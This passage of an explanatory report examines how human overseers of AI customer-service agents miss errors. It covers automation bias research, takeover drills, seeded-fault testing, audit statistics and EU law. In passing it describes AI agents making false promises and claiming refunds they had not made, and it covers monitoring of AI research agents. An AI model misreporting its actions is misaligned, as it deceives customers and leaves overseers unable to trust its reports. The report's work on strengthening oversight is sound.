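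Productivity targets can do more damage if they count alerts cleared per hour. Dismissing an alert takes 45 seconds, while acting on it takes six minutes and 45 seconds, so the easiest way for an overseer to look productive is to decide that nothing is wrong. An overseer who does the job properly and never pauses can clear about 22 alerts an hour. To reach a target of 30, she would have to skip more than a third of the takeovers that customers need.

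A target for the share of conversations that the AI agent finishes alone has the same effect, because each takeover counts against it. Even a reward for hard cases can cause problems. *A Field Experiment on Uniform Incentives and Reward Attainability in Multitasking Service* (2026) describes a six-week trial in which a large company offered chat workers a bonus for resolving difficult cases. The paper raises the concern that workers with several cases open may focus on those where the bonus looks easiest to earn and neglect the other difficult cases.

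Managers would do better to measure how quickly overseers open alerts, and to have a second person check whether a sample of dismissals and takeovers were right. They should tell overseers plainly that a takeover that turns out to be unnecessary won't count against them. Managers can still look for people who take over far more often than colleagues with the same alerts, but they should treat the difference as a reason to talk to them.

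### Do the savings survive?

At £24 an hour, six overseers cost £144, or 12p for each of the 1,200 conversations. If people handled every conversation at six minutes each, wages would be at least £2.40 per conversation. Oversight would therefore cost 5% of the wages saved, before the supplier's fees. Adding two people for approvals and one to sort correction reports would raise the cost to 18p per conversation. With a span of four, the overseers alone would cost 60p, a quarter of the wages saved, which a bank might accept for calls about fraud.

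Giving each conversation its own overseer would save almost nothing. *Large-Area Emergency Lockdowns with Automated Driving Systems* similarly argues that if each vehicle has its own remote driver, the only saving over a driver on board comes from lower wages through outsourcing.

Small centres save less, because they can't pool work across a large team. With 120 conversations an hour instead of 1,200, one overseer could do the work, but an alert would wait an average of 108 seconds, and nobody would cover her breaks. With two overseers, the wait almost disappears, but the span falls to six and the cost rises to 40p per conversation. Large centres have the same problem at night.

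Staff savings are also larger when the work can wait. *An Agent-Based Discrete Event Simulation of Teleoperated Driving in Freight Transport Operations* (2023) simulated remotely driven trucks and found that 60 operators could drive 100 trucks without loss, because trucks stand idle between trips. With average waits of 10 to 15 minutes, 45 operators could complete more than 95% of the distance in the original time. A customer in a six-minute chat won't wait 10 to 15 minutes for a person.

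For a large centre, overseers' wages are unlikely to decide whether the AI agent pays for itself. The errors overseers miss could matter more. If each of the seven problems an hour that trigger no alert costs the company or the customer £50, the total is about £360 an hour, two and a half times what the six overseers cost.

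## Why overseers miss errors, and what counters it

Overseers can approve wrong refunds and miss false promises even when a company employs enough of them and keeps their alert lists short. Psychologists have studied the same problem for decades in people who monitor aircraft and industrial plants. They distinguish several causes, and a remedy for one may do nothing for another.

### Four ways to miss an error

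Suppose the AI agent asks Priya to approve a £60 refund. Its summary states that the customer has sent back a pair of shoes, but the warehouse record next to it shows that the box was empty. Priya finds the summary convincing and approves the refund. This is an example of automation bias, because she accepted the AI agent's account without checking it against evidence she already had.

Complacency means checking too rarely because the system usually works. After three weeks in which every problem came with an alert, Priya stops opening conversations that have none. The AI agent then starts wrongly telling customers they can cancel a contract free of charge. No alert fires, and nobody reads those chats until the first customers complain about their bills.

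Attention also declines when someone watches for a long time and little happens. In the fourth hour of a night shift, Priya reads a chat message in which the AI agent gives the wrong deadline, but she doesn't take it in, even though she hasn't decided to trust the agent.

The fourth cause is that overseers lose their grasp of the work. Priya takes over a call about a payment that the bank sent back. She hasn't processed a refund herself for eight months. She noticed the problem in time, but she can't solve it because she doesn't know the new returns system and hasn't followed what the AI agent has tried so far.

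Complacency and automation bias overlap in practice. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a 2010 review, concludes that attention plays a central role in both, and that both affect experts as well as beginners.

Some apparent lapses are reasonable decisions. Alberdi et al. (2009) warn that the term "over-reliance" can hide the real causes of an error and lead to the wrong remedy. At the example centre's middle alert setting, about 1,113 conversations an hour trigger no alert, and about seven of those (one in 155) need a person. An overseer who read them at random, at 95 seconds each, would find one roughly every four hours, so it is reasonable for her to look at the alerts instead.

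### The flight-simulator experiments

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, tested 40 people on a PC flight simulation. In four 30-minute sessions, participants steered and managed the fuel by hand while software monitored for malfunctions, and they had to notice the ones it missed. The software's reliability stayed constant for some participants, either high or low, and alternated between low and high every ten minutes for others. After about 20 minutes, participants whose software had constant reliability caught far fewer of its failures than those whose software varied.

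When monitoring was the only task, participants caught the failures very efficiently, however reliable the software was, so time alone doesn't explain the lapses. People who had other things to do seem to have turned their attention to the tasks that needed it most. Overseers in mixed roles like the one at Alibaba may miss errors for the same reason. An overseer with no customers of her own is in a better position, but she still has to divide her attention among many conversations.

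*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) compared people doing a simulated flight task with and without a computer that monitored the systems and recommended actions. Skitka's report to NASA, *Automation*, gives the details of what appears to be the same experiment. Eighty students had to respond to 100 events, such as a gauge entering its red zone. Half the students had an aid that announced events and told them what to do, but it failed to announce six events and gave a wrong instruction on six other occasions. These students knew that the aid could be wrong and that the gauges were always right.

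| Average per person | With the aid | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Unannounced events missed, out of 6 | 2.44 | 0.18 |
| Wrong instructions followed, out of 6 | 3.92 | None given |
| Correct responses, out of 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

Skitka calls missing an event an omission error and following a wrong instruction a commission error. In a contact centre, an overseer makes an omission error by missing a false promise because no alert fired, and an approver makes a commission error by agreeing to a wrong refund.

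The aid still improved the students' overall performance, because it was right most of the time. A company could accept the new errors if they did no more harm than the ones the aid prevented. That is less likely if the aid fails on the unusual cases, where a mistake may do more harm.

On average, the students underrated the aid, estimating that it announced 81% of events when it announced 94%. But those who felt it had taken over responsibility for the monitoring made more errors of both kinds. Telling overseers that the AI agent makes mistakes is therefore unlikely to be enough if they still believe the alert software is responsible for catching those mistakes.

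### Bainbridge's irony

In 1983, Lisanne Bainbridge described the "ironies of automation". According to *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, she argued that the more an automated system can do, the more its operator loses the skill and awareness needed to step in, leaving the operator least prepared when intervention matters most.

The argument applies only partly to contact centres. At the example centre, six overseers share about 29 takeovers an hour, so each handles about 38 in an eight-hour shift and gets plenty of practice at rescuing conversations. But they lose contact with ordinary cases. If they rarely see a correct refund from start to finish, a slightly wrong one will look less strange to them. An approver who only clicks yes or no loses more, and a worker hired straight into oversight may never learn the job.

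### People overseeing language-model agents

In some recent experiments, people judge a proposal or a finished piece of work, much as an approver does, and have time to look at the evidence before they answer. In others, people watch an AI agent while it acts and have to notice errors in time without being prompted for a decision. Results from the first kind of experiment probably overstate how well people would catch errors on a live call.

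*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) examines how people review finished work. Thirty-six people each completed six programming tasks with an AI coding agent. In a third of the tasks, the agent's code had a hidden defect but passed the automatic checks. Participants knew that the checks covered only basic functions, yet they fixed the defect in just 28 of 71 such tasks. In 34 of the other 43, they rated their confidence in the code at 4 or 5 out of 5.

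Participants who resolved the defect averaged 10.8 minutes on the task, compared with 5.8 for those who didn't. Some of the extra time must have gone into the repair. They also spent a larger share of their time not typing (62% against 43%), possibly because they were reading and thinking. A contact centre that judges overseers by how much they click could therefore be rewarding those who may be less likely to fix errors.

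Skill at the underlying task seemed to help. Beginners resolved 17% of the hidden defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no clear difference. If the same holds in contact centres, a worker who knows refunds well will make a better approver than one who mainly knows the software.

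In another third of the tasks, the code visibly failed the checks. When a hidden defect came in the next task, participants resolved it in 12 of 24 cases. When one correct task came in between, they resolved it in only 1 of 11. These samples are small, but they suggest that an approver who has just caught a bad refund may read the next request carefully and then return to her old habits on the one after.

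The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a larger experiment, in which 2,784 people did an annotation task with suggestions labelled as coming from an AI. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra effort. This supports making it as easy to refuse as to approve.

Better displays don't necessarily stop overseers from missing errors. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) tested a new interface for checking the work of AI agents that operate a computer. Users found errors faster and felt more confident, but their judgements were not meaningfully more accurate. A contact centre that evaluates a new screen by asking overseers whether they like it could easily mistake their confidence for better accuracy.

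People don't always defer to AI. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), people from the United States Military Academy and the general public made an identification, saw an AI recommendation and could then change their answer. They switched to a wrong recommendation in 9.0% of cases in one group and 3.9% in the other. Both groups more often made the opposite mistake of rejecting correct advice. At an approval gate, that would mean refusing customers money they are owed. Switching may have been rare partly because participants had committed to an answer before they saw the AI's.

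Fewer studies have looked at people watching an AI agent live. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, had people supervise an AI agent as it used websites with manipulative designs, such as a misleading request to consent to advertising. The supervisors could override the agent at any time. The agent avoided more of the traps with a person watching than alone, but the two together still fell for some. Supervising was mentally tiring and narrowed people's attention to one part of the screen or task. Each person watched a single AI agent, while an overseer at the example centre has a span of 20.

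*Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026) describes a person working live with several AI agents on laboratory measurements. Over three experiments, the person detected 12%, 12% and 26% of the errors made by one group of agents. These figures are low partly because the AI agents often corrected themselves or each other first. The agents tended to find faults in code and logs, while the person noticed that the measurements had drifted towards the wrong type of structure. A contact centre could divide the work similarly, leaving checks against the records to software and asking people whether an answer makes sense for the customer.

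Overseers also have to do more than notice errors. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar and Passi (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers who use AI agents. Besides monitoring the agents and reviewing their work afterwards, the developers set limits in advance and planned the work with the agents. An overseer on a live call can do little of this preparation, so the company has to do it for her by restricting what the AI agent may do.

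### Does overseeing wear down the overseer?

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi go further than Bainbridge, arguing in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (August 2026) that "oversight degrades the overseer". An AI agent produces more material than a person can read properly, so overseers take shortcuts, such as trusting a fluent summary. The agent also does the work that used to keep their knowledge and judgement in practice. As these abilities weaken, overseers step in less often and get even less practice.

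One of the three objections the paper answers is that the effects are modest and people will adapt, as they did to search engines. The paper replies that a search engine gives people results to evaluate, whereas an AI agent takes actions that they have to authorise while a longer plan is under way. It also argues that AI agents are changing too fast for people to catch up. The tasks do differ, but that doesn't show that people can't adapt. In the programming experiment, participants resolved 28% of the hidden defects in the first round and 51% in the second, after seeing how their earlier work turned out. That improvement came within a single session, so it is weak evidence of what happens over months of routine work.

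Mitchell and colleagues partly agree with another objection, that better explanations and logs will solve the problem, but they point out that an explanation can itself be wrong or make people trust the AI agent more than they should. The experiment in which a new interface raised confidence but not accuracy supports their caution. A better screen also can't make up for an exhausting shift or an overseer who doesn't know the job.

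The last objection is that better-trained AI agents will make oversight unnecessary. The paper replies that this relies on advances nobody has demonstrated, while laws and safety rules require oversight now. It also questions whether training on people's preferences would be enough, because people tend to prefer fluent, agreeable answers even when these make them less sceptical.

This reply is reasonable but incomplete, because weaker oversight doesn't have to leave customers worse off. If a better AI agent reduces the number of conversations that go wrong from 36 an hour to 12, while the share that overseers catch falls from 80% to 50%, the number they miss still drops slightly, from about seven an hour to six. But the company would be wrong to credit its overseers with the improvement, and it would be poorly prepared if a faulty update brought the old error rate back.

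Experiments clearly show that people miss errors when a system is usually right, and that this sometimes begins within minutes. The claim that months of overseeing erode a person's abilities is mostly an inference. The paper is a position paper with no experiment, and much of its evidence concerns people who use AI for their own work. One study it cites found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model, but that is not a measure of how well anyone oversees an AI agent. A better test would give overseers comparable cases when they start and again six months later, and compare their results with those of workers who had continued to serve customers. In the meantime, the risk is plausible enough to justify cheap precautions.

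### Remedies and when to use them

Mitchell and colleagues list many remedies but don't report how large an effect each has, so the evidence for most of them is indirect. Some are also far too slow to use during a live call.

| Remedy | Approval gate | Live call | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging before seeing the AI's proposal | Risky requests only | Too slow | Indirect |
| Giving reasons | Risky requests only | Afterwards | Weak |
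| Rotation and breaks | Between requests | Between calls | Indirect |
| Regular unassisted work | Away from the queue | Away from the list | Indirect |
| Separate roles | Yes | Set up beforehand | Mostly reasoning |
| Training about the bias | Before the shift | Before the shift | Helps with commission errors only |

**Judging first.** The approver sees the order, the warehouse record and the policy, and enters the refund she thinks is due. The software shows the AI agent's proposal only after she has done this. This should stop the proposal from influencing her, and it leaves a record of her own judgement. The low rates of automation bias in *What is Human in Judgment?* fit this explanation, but the study didn't compare judging first with seeing the advice first.

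The longer procedure also takes time. With 60 approval requests an hour and one approver, increasing the average decision from 30 seconds to 45 would lengthen the average wait from 30 seconds to two and a quarter minutes. If only one request in ten needed the longer procedure, the average wait would rise to 35 seconds, which is a good reason to reserve it for changes of payout account and large refunds.

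An overseer who takes over a live call has to know what the AI agent has said before she can answer, and the customer is waiting. If she opens by restating the problem, she at least has to form her own view of it.

**Reasons for risky approvals.** A contact centre could require approvers to name the record that justifies a payment before they release it. However, making people accountable for their decisions may not be enough to change their behaviour. Mosier, Skitka and Heers had airline pilots fly simulated flights and made some of them more accountable for their performance, with no significant effect. Pilots who said they felt accountable, regardless of group, checked the automation more and made fewer errors, but they may have been more careful people already.

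The same pilots tended to remember signals that had never appeared. An overseer who explains a takeover after the call may also recall evidence she didn't see, so the software should show her the log while she writes. At an approval gate, a short question about the evidence is better than a free-text box, which people will soon fill with the same phrase every time.

More time per decision may not help by itself. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a paper on AI advice in pathology, notes that findings are mixed on whether time pressure increases automation bias, and that the effect may depend on the task.

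**Rotation and breaks.** Complacency appeared after 20 minutes in the 1993 experiment, which is a reason to vary the work, but that figure hasn't been tested as a limit for contact-centre shifts. Breaks alone are unlikely to be enough. The students in Skitka's experiment worked in blocks of just over eight minutes, with a rest halfway through the session, and still missed two in five of the unannounced events.

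The company also has to cover for whoever is away, or alerts will wait longer. A seventh overseer on duty at the example centre would allow one person to be doing something else at all times, and would cost 2p per conversation. Overseers should swap between cases, since swapping during a call would make the customer deal with yet another person.

**Regular unassisted work.** An overseer who is off the list can serve ordinary customers from start to finish without the AI agent. In twenty minutes she can handle about three conversations, which keeps her familiar with the systems and with normal cases. The programming experiment offers some indirect support, because skill at the task was linked to finding defects and experience with AI agents was not. The experiment did not test whether regular practice preserves that skill.

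People shouldn't give approvals they benefit from. For example, a manager whose bonus depends on the AI agent's containment rate shouldn't decide which conversations need a person. This follows from ordinary caution about incentives and takes little effort.

Adding a second person to do the same check may not help. In another experiment, Skitka had 144 students do the flight task alone or in pairs. The pairs missed as many events and followed as many wrong instructions as people working alone. Each co-pilot also had arithmetic to do, which may have distracted them, but a second overseer may be busy with other work too. A second approver is more likely to help if she decides without seeing the first person's answer. There isn't time for that during a live call, so the second check has to come afterwards.

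**Training about the bias.** The experiment with pairs also compared three kinds of training. Students who learned about omission and commission errors followed an average of 2.59 of the six wrong instructions, compared with 3.84 after ordinary training. Those who were told that they must verify every instruction followed 3.31, which was not a reliable improvement. Showing the word "Verify" next to each instruction made no difference. None of the training reduced the number of unannounced events that students missed.

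It is therefore worth giving approvers a short course on automation bias, with examples of convincing but wrong refund requests. The course would probably do less for overseers of live conversations than better alerts would, because knowing about the bias doesn't help them choose which of 120 conversations to open.

### Awareness as a legal duty

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to enable overseers to remain aware of automation bias. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) criticises this requirement because it doesn't explicitly require anyone to reduce the bias. A provider might think a warning in the manual was enough to comply. Skitka's results suggest that training would do more than a warning, but would still not reduce omission errors.

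The Act also names automation bias only in the provider's duties, although the deployer controls many of its causes. In a contact centre, the software supplier designs the screen and writes the instructions, but the company running the centre sets the workload and the hours. The Act doesn't explicitly require deployers to make overseers aware of automation bias, but Laux and Ruschemeier argue that deployers plausibly have this duty too, since Article 26 requires them to provide overseers who are competent, trained and supported.

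Enforcement would be difficult because awareness is a state of mind, and one wrong approval doesn't prove bias, since careful people also make mistakes. A court would probably have to rely on experts to examine the working conditions and the records, for example to see whether someone had approved hundreds of requests within seconds. For some decisions, people may also disagree about the right answer.

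Laux and Ruschemeier also see a risk of overcorrection. A provider that worries only about automation bias could design its system so that overseers reject the AI's output too often. Some people in *What is Human in Judgment?* rejected good advice, which shows that this concern is realistic. In lending, a customer could be refused a loan she should have had.

Making overseers aware of the bias doesn't settle the company's position under data protection law either. The EU's Court of Justice held in its *SCHUFA* judgment that a credit score can count as an automated decision if the lender's final decision depends heavily on it, even when a person formally makes that final decision. Laux and Ruschemeier conclude that a company could meet its oversight duties under the AI Act and still be making automated decisions under Article 22 of the GDPR.

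They propose that the technical standards for the AI Act refer to current research on automation bias, perhaps through a checklist of causes and remedies. They suggest that testing each oversight arrangement for bias might be best, but expect lawmakers to find this too expensive to require for every high-risk system. Testing should be cheaper for a contact centre than for most, because its software already records every approval and the centre can add known errors (seeded faults) to the ordinary queue.

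## Testing whether the oversight works

A company has to test its overseers to know how many of the AI agent's errors they catch, even if it has trained them and given them breaks and a good screen. It has to check that they are able to prevent harm, then measure how often they do.

### Four conditions to check on the floor

In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) argue that oversight is effective only if the overseer meets four conditions. She needs causal power, which is the ability to change what the system does or what results from it. She needs epistemic access, which is enough knowledge of the situation to recognise a risk and know how to reduce it. She needs self-control, which is the ability to choose an action and carry it out, and she lacks it if she is exhausted or too bored to pay attention. She also needs fitting intentions,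 meaning that she wants to reduce the risk.

An inspector with a test account can check each condition at an overseer's desk.

| Condition | Question for the overseer | Where to check the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Causal power | Can you stop this test refund now? | The test payment system |
| Epistemic access | What has the AI agent done for this customer, and how do you know? | The action log |
| Self-control | How long have you been watching, and what else are you doing? | The rota and the list of open tasks |
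| Fitting intentions | What happens to you if you take over and it wasn't necessary? | Targets, bonus rules and past appraisals |

Sterz and colleagues warn about "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that doesn't work. Another example is a takeover button that mutes the AI agent but lets it go on issuing refunds. The button would appear to work on the overseer's screen, so the inspector has to check the payment system. An override that is available only for a split second is hardly better.

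If an overseer lacks epistemic access, the inspector needs to know why. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, ask whether overseers have the right information, whether they can detect the relevant signs, and whether they interpret them correctly. Suppose Priya doesn't notice that a promised refund was never paid. If the payment record wasn't on her screen, the company should add it. If it was there but hard to spot among ten other lines, the company should change the layout. If she read "request sent" as "paid", she needs training.

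Overseers' intentions are the hardest to inspect, because nearly all overseers will say they want to help customers. It is more useful to look at what the company rewards and punishes, including any requirement to file a report after an override.

The inspector should also ask each person on the shift separately who would act on a particular alert. When Gaube and colleagues tried their template for documenting oversight on a hiring system, they found that two people shared the oversight role and there was a risk that neither would take responsibility.

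### Timed takeover drills

In a takeover drill, a staff member plays a customer, the AI agent makes a planned mistake, and the company times the response. The drill uses a test account and a dummy payment system.

Measuring only how quickly somebody opens an alert can be misleading. Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026), in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, propose adding up three delays in the oversight of AI agents that do research: from action to alert, from alert to review, and from review to remedy. They cite an incident at OpenAI in which software flagged an AI agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. Stopping the run took another two and a half hours.

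Suppose the alert at the example centre fires 40 seconds after a false promise, Priya opens the chat 25 seconds later, and the customer gets a correction 50 seconds after that. The customer has believed the promise for 115 seconds, which is probably acceptable. The same response would be far too late to stop a payment that leaves within two seconds.

The company should hold some drills at night and at the busiest time of day, and include awkward cases, such as two overseers clicking at the same time or no overseer being free. It should put an extra overseer on duty so that the drills don't keep real customers waiting. Twenty successful drills are encouraging but don't prove much, because a system that fails 14% of the time would have about a 5% chance of passing all 20.

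### Seeded faults

Seeded faults are errors planted on purpose to test whether overseers notice them at all, which drills for speed don't measure. Some industries already test people this way. Pistillo and colleagues describe how the US Transportation Security Administration projects images of fictitious weapons onto airport screeners' live X-ray feeds. American clinical laboratories must process test samples alongside those of real patients, without being told the test samples' known results. Pistillo and colleagues report that AI companies have tested their monitoring software in a similar way, but that nobody has published a comparable test of the people who review what the software flags.

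A contact centre must never plant errors in a real customer's conversation to test its oversight. Giving a customer a false deadline to see whether the human supervisor notices could cost the customer money, and so could leaving a real error uncorrected for the same purpose. The centre should use simulated conversations, or replay real ones with the personal details removed.

*Known Good, Known Bad* (2026) sets out a procedure for testing AI judgement in science that also works here:

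1. Establish the right answer independently, for example by having two experienced workers check the conversation and the records.
2. Keep that verified version.
3. Make a copy with one known change, such as a return period of 60 days instead of 30.
4. Show the faulty copy to some overseers as ordinary work and to others as an announced audit.

Comparing how overseers perform when they know about the audit and when they don't helps to explain failures. If they catch 85% of the faults when they know and 55% when they don't, they can recognise the faults but aren't looking closely enough. If they catch 55% both times, they probably lack knowledge or information, and a break won't help.

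Suppose the example centre's overseers catch 42 of 60 seeded faults, or 70%. With so few faults, the true rate could be quite different. A common way to calculate the range is the Wilson interval:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here *p* is 0.70, *n* is 60, and *z* is 1.96 for 95% confidence, which gives a range of roughly 57% to 80%. A manager who needs overseers to catch at least 75% can't tell from this test whether they do. Narrowing the range to about five percentage points either side would take around 320 faults, which a centre could collect over several months.

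An average can also hide a serious weakness. If the 60 faults were 15 of each kind, the 42 that overseers caught might have been 14 rude replies, 12 missed signs of distress, 9 false statements and only 7 refunds that the AI agent claimed to have made but hadn't.

The test needs faultless conversations too, because an overseer who steps in every time will catch every fault. Suppose Priya catches 70% of the faults and steps in needlessly in 10% of the faultless conversations, while her colleague Omar catches 90% and steps in needlessly in 30%. Gaube and colleagues treat monitoring as a signal detection task. In signal detection theory, d′ measures how well someone can tell the two kinds of conversation apart. It is calculated as d′ = z(share of faults caught) − z(share of needless interventions), where z converts a share into a position on the normal curve. Both overseers score about 1.8.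 Omar steps in more readily than Priya but is no better at recognising errors, so before sending either of them for training, the company should agree with both when to step in.

These results describe how overseers handle the conversations they see. If the alert software catches 80% of the conversations that need a person and overseers recognise the problem in 70% of those, only 56% get help, or about 20 of the 36 an hour. The company can measure the combined rate directly by feeding the faults through the alert software instead of showing them straight to overseers.

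Real detection rates are probably lower still. Pistillo and colleagues note that people behave differently when they suspect a test, and overseers who meet a fault in every fifth conversation will look harder than usual. Spreading the test cases thinly through normal work reduces this problem. If one approval request in 50 is a test and the centre handles 60 requests an hour, collecting 60 results takes about 50 hours. The system must block payment on test requests, whatever the approver decides.

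The ICO's *Human review*, part of the UK data protection regulator's guidance on auditing AI, suggests a harder test, in which a reviewer who disagrees with the AI is given deliberately misleading information. For example, the AI might recommend a refund for a pair of shoes, and the approver might refuse it because the returned box was empty. The test system could then reply, without any supporting record, that the warehouse has since found the shoes, and a good approver would ask for the record.

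### Auditing conversations without alerts

Seeded faults test only for errors that somebody thought of. To find the others, people have to read randomly chosen conversations that triggered no alert. *Mechanizing the User's Eye* (2026) cites a study of 22 incidents in a working AI agent system. People looking at what users saw caught about 70% of the incidents, while automated tests and checks caught almost none of those in which the system had produced something false but plausible. The study covered only one system, but alerts in contact centres also miss confident false answers.

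An audit that finds no failures only limits how high the failure rate is likely to be. If a share *p* of conversations are failures, the chance that *n* randomly chosen ones are all good is (1 − p)ⁿ. For 300 conversations, this chance falls to 5% when *p* is about 1%, so a clean audit of that size suggests that the failure rate is below roughly 1%. Dividing 3 by the number of conversations gives approximately the same limit. At the example centre, about 1,113 conversations an hour trigger no alert, so a failure rate of 1% among them would mean about 11 unnoticed failures an hour.

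The actual failure rate there is about 0.65%, or seven customers an hour. At that rate, an audit of 300 would find no failures with a probability of 0.9935³⁰⁰, or 14%, and four or more with a probability of 13%. A manager who treated the first result as a success and the second as a crisis would be reacting to chance.

| Conversations read | Reading time at 95 seconds each | Chance of a clean audit at 0.65% | Highest plausible rate if clean |
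|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.6 hours | 52% | 3% |
| 300 | 7.9 hours | 14% | 1% |
| 460 | 12 hours | 5% | 0.65% |
| 1,000 | 26 hours | 0.1% | 0.3% |

The table assumes that auditors recognise every failure. If they recognise only 70%, an audit of 300 conversations finds no failures one time in four. Auditors should therefore check each conversation against the payment records and the policy, which takes longer than just reading it.

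The number of conversations read matters much more than their share of the total. The European Data Protection Supervisor's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026), written for the EU's own institutions, gives 10% of decision logs as an example sampling rate. At the example centre, reading 10% of the conversations without alerts would keep about three people busy all the time. At a small centre, 10% might be only a few dozen conversations a week, and reading them would reveal very little.

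The EDPS also recommends sampling different outcomes, which in a contact centre means refused refunds as well as paid ones. Auditors can read extra conversations that look suspicious, but they should count these separately, since adding them to the random sample would inflate the failure rate.

### Comparing outcomes with and without intervention

Overseers may catch errors without helping customers much. Gaube and colleagues define effective oversight as oversight that reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. Measuring this requires comparing what happened with what would have happened if nobody had stepped in.

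Overseers take over conversations that are going badly, so those customers will often be less satisfied than others even if every takeover helped. Comparing conversations with and without a takeover is therefore unfair to overseers. The Alibaba experiment also lacked a fair comparison, because the company didn't leave any comparably frustrated customers with the AI agent.

A company could fill the gap with a randomised trial limited to minor problems. When an overseer thinks a low-risk conversation would benefit from a takeover, the software would randomly assign it to her or leave it with the AI agent. Customers could still ask for a person. The trial should exclude anyone in distress, anyone who could lose money and anyone who has received a false answer.

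If 43% of these customers would normally contact the company again within a week, as at Taobao, and takeovers cut this to 33%, the trial would need about 370 conversations in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If half of the example centre's 29 takeovers an hour qualified, collecting these conversations would take about 51 hours. The result wouldn't apply to serious cases, so the centre has to rely on drills and seeded faults for those.

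### What a low override rate means

Managers often look first at the override rate, the share of the AI agent's proposals that people reject, because the software records it automatically. But very different situations can produce the same rate. If 1% of proposed refunds are wrong and an approver catches 90% of those, she overrides 0.9% of requests. If 3% are wrong and she catches only 30%, she also overrides 0.9%, but about 21 wrong refunds get through in every 1,000 requests instead of one.

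Review time can help distinguish attentive reviewers from those who approve without reading. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* suggests watching for reviews that get shorter while approval rates stay the same, and for reviews that take no longer for complex cases. It also suggests tracking whether reviewers ask for more information when the stakes are higher. An attentive reviewer might spend 15 seconds on a standard refund and a minute on one with conflicting records. Someone who spends four seconds on both can't be reading the evidence, since even 40 words take about ten seconds to read.

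To use this test, the company needs a measure of difficulty that doesn't depend on the approver, such as the amount of money, the number of records involved or whether those records conflict. An approver who has seen 5,000 refunds will recognise an ordinary one quickly, so the company should check whether she still slows down for difficult ones.

| Overrides | Time on difficult cases | Seeded faults | Likely explanation |
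|---|---|---|---|
| Few | Longer | Catches most | The AI agent is good |
| Few | Same few seconds | Misses many | The approver isn't reading |
| Few | Longer | Misses many | She lacks knowledge or information |
| Many | Longer | Catches most | The AI agent often errs |
| Many | Short | Catches most, but rejects good requests too | She distrusts the AI agent |

A change in an approver's override rate over a shift may indicate tiredness, but detecting a change takes a lot of data. If an approver handles 60 requests an hour and 1% of them are wrong, they see about one bad request in the first two hours of a shift and one in the last two. The company would have to combine data from dozens of shifts to tell whether the override rate had changed.

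According to Data Protection Report, the ICO wants companies' risk reports to flag reviewers who routinely agree with a system and can't show that they genuinely assessed its outputs.

### Watching the overseers

Most of these tests require the company to record what its overseers do, down to the second. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* acknowledges that this is workplace surveillance and that companies may use the data for other purposes, such as performance reviews. Overseers who fear this have good reason to focus on keeping their figures good instead of protecting customers.

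The paper also warns about Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being reliable once it becomes a target. If a company sets a minimum review time, some approvers will leave each request open while they do something else. If it sets a minimum override rate, some will refuse refunds that customers are owed. Sterz and colleagues mention that a badly designed job can lead people to override a system just to feel needed. Managers can also game the figures by seeding only easy faults or auditing only the quiet hours. The EDPS checklist lists error detection and override frequency as possible performance indicators. Error detection is a reasonable indicator for a whole team, but nobody should have a target for override frequency.

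Small samples are another reason not to rank individuals. An overseer who catches seven of ten seeded faults could have a true detection rate anywhere from about 40% to 89%. If all six overseers at the example centre had the same true rate of 70%, there would still be a 62% chance that at least one caught five or fewer out of ten. A manager who disciplined the lowest scorer would therefore usually be punishing someone for bad luck.

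It is fairer to tell overseers that the centre uses seeded faults, without saying when, and to report results for the team. Each overseer can see her own results, and a run of misses can lead to a break or more training. The company should write down what data it records, who can see the data and when it deletes them, and agree not to use the data to decide pay or dismissals. None of these tests requires webcams or keystroke counts.

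As with approvals, nobody whose bonus depends on the AI agent's success should run the tests. The ICO's guidance says human reviewers should be independent and able to influence senior decisions, and the same should apply to the people who test them.

### Blame without control

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how people can take the blame for failures they had little power to prevent. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, the nearest human operator takes the blame, which protects the reputation of the technology and of those who designed and managed it.

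One of her examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away, but the control room had no direct indicator of the water level. The operators were misled by their other readings and shut off the emergency pumps. The press blamed human error, although managers had known for weeks about the clogging problem that started the accident.

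In 2018, a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Uber's software had failed to identify her correctly, and the car's built-in automatic braking was disabled while that software was driving. The local police chief nevertheless said that Uber was probably not at fault and that he wouldn't rule out charges against the safety driver, whose job was to take over in an emergency. The driver may have been partly to blame, since she may have been looking at her phone, but Elish questions whether anyone should have relied on a person to step in at the last moment.

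An overseer in a contact centre could easily end up in the same position. Suppose the AI agent wrongly tells a customer that her travel insurance covers a medical condition, no alert fires, and she later faces a bill for £8,000. The log lists Priya as the overseer on duty, but she had 19 other conversations to watch and no reason to open this one. The company could still truthfully tell the customer, and perhaps a regulator, that a trained person was supervising the conversation.

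Sterz and colleagues hold that a person is morally responsible for an outcome only if she had causal power, epistemic access and self-control. Investigators should therefore ask whether Priya could have corrected the false answer in time, whether she could have known about it, and whether she was in a fit state to act. If any answer is no, the fault lies elsewhere, probably with whoever set the alerts, the span or the shift.

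Overseers seem to notice when their control isn't real. *Don't blame me* (2026) is a study of human oversight that involved a drone crash. Participants who had no meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and saw a weaker link between their actions and the crash than those who had a meaningful choice.

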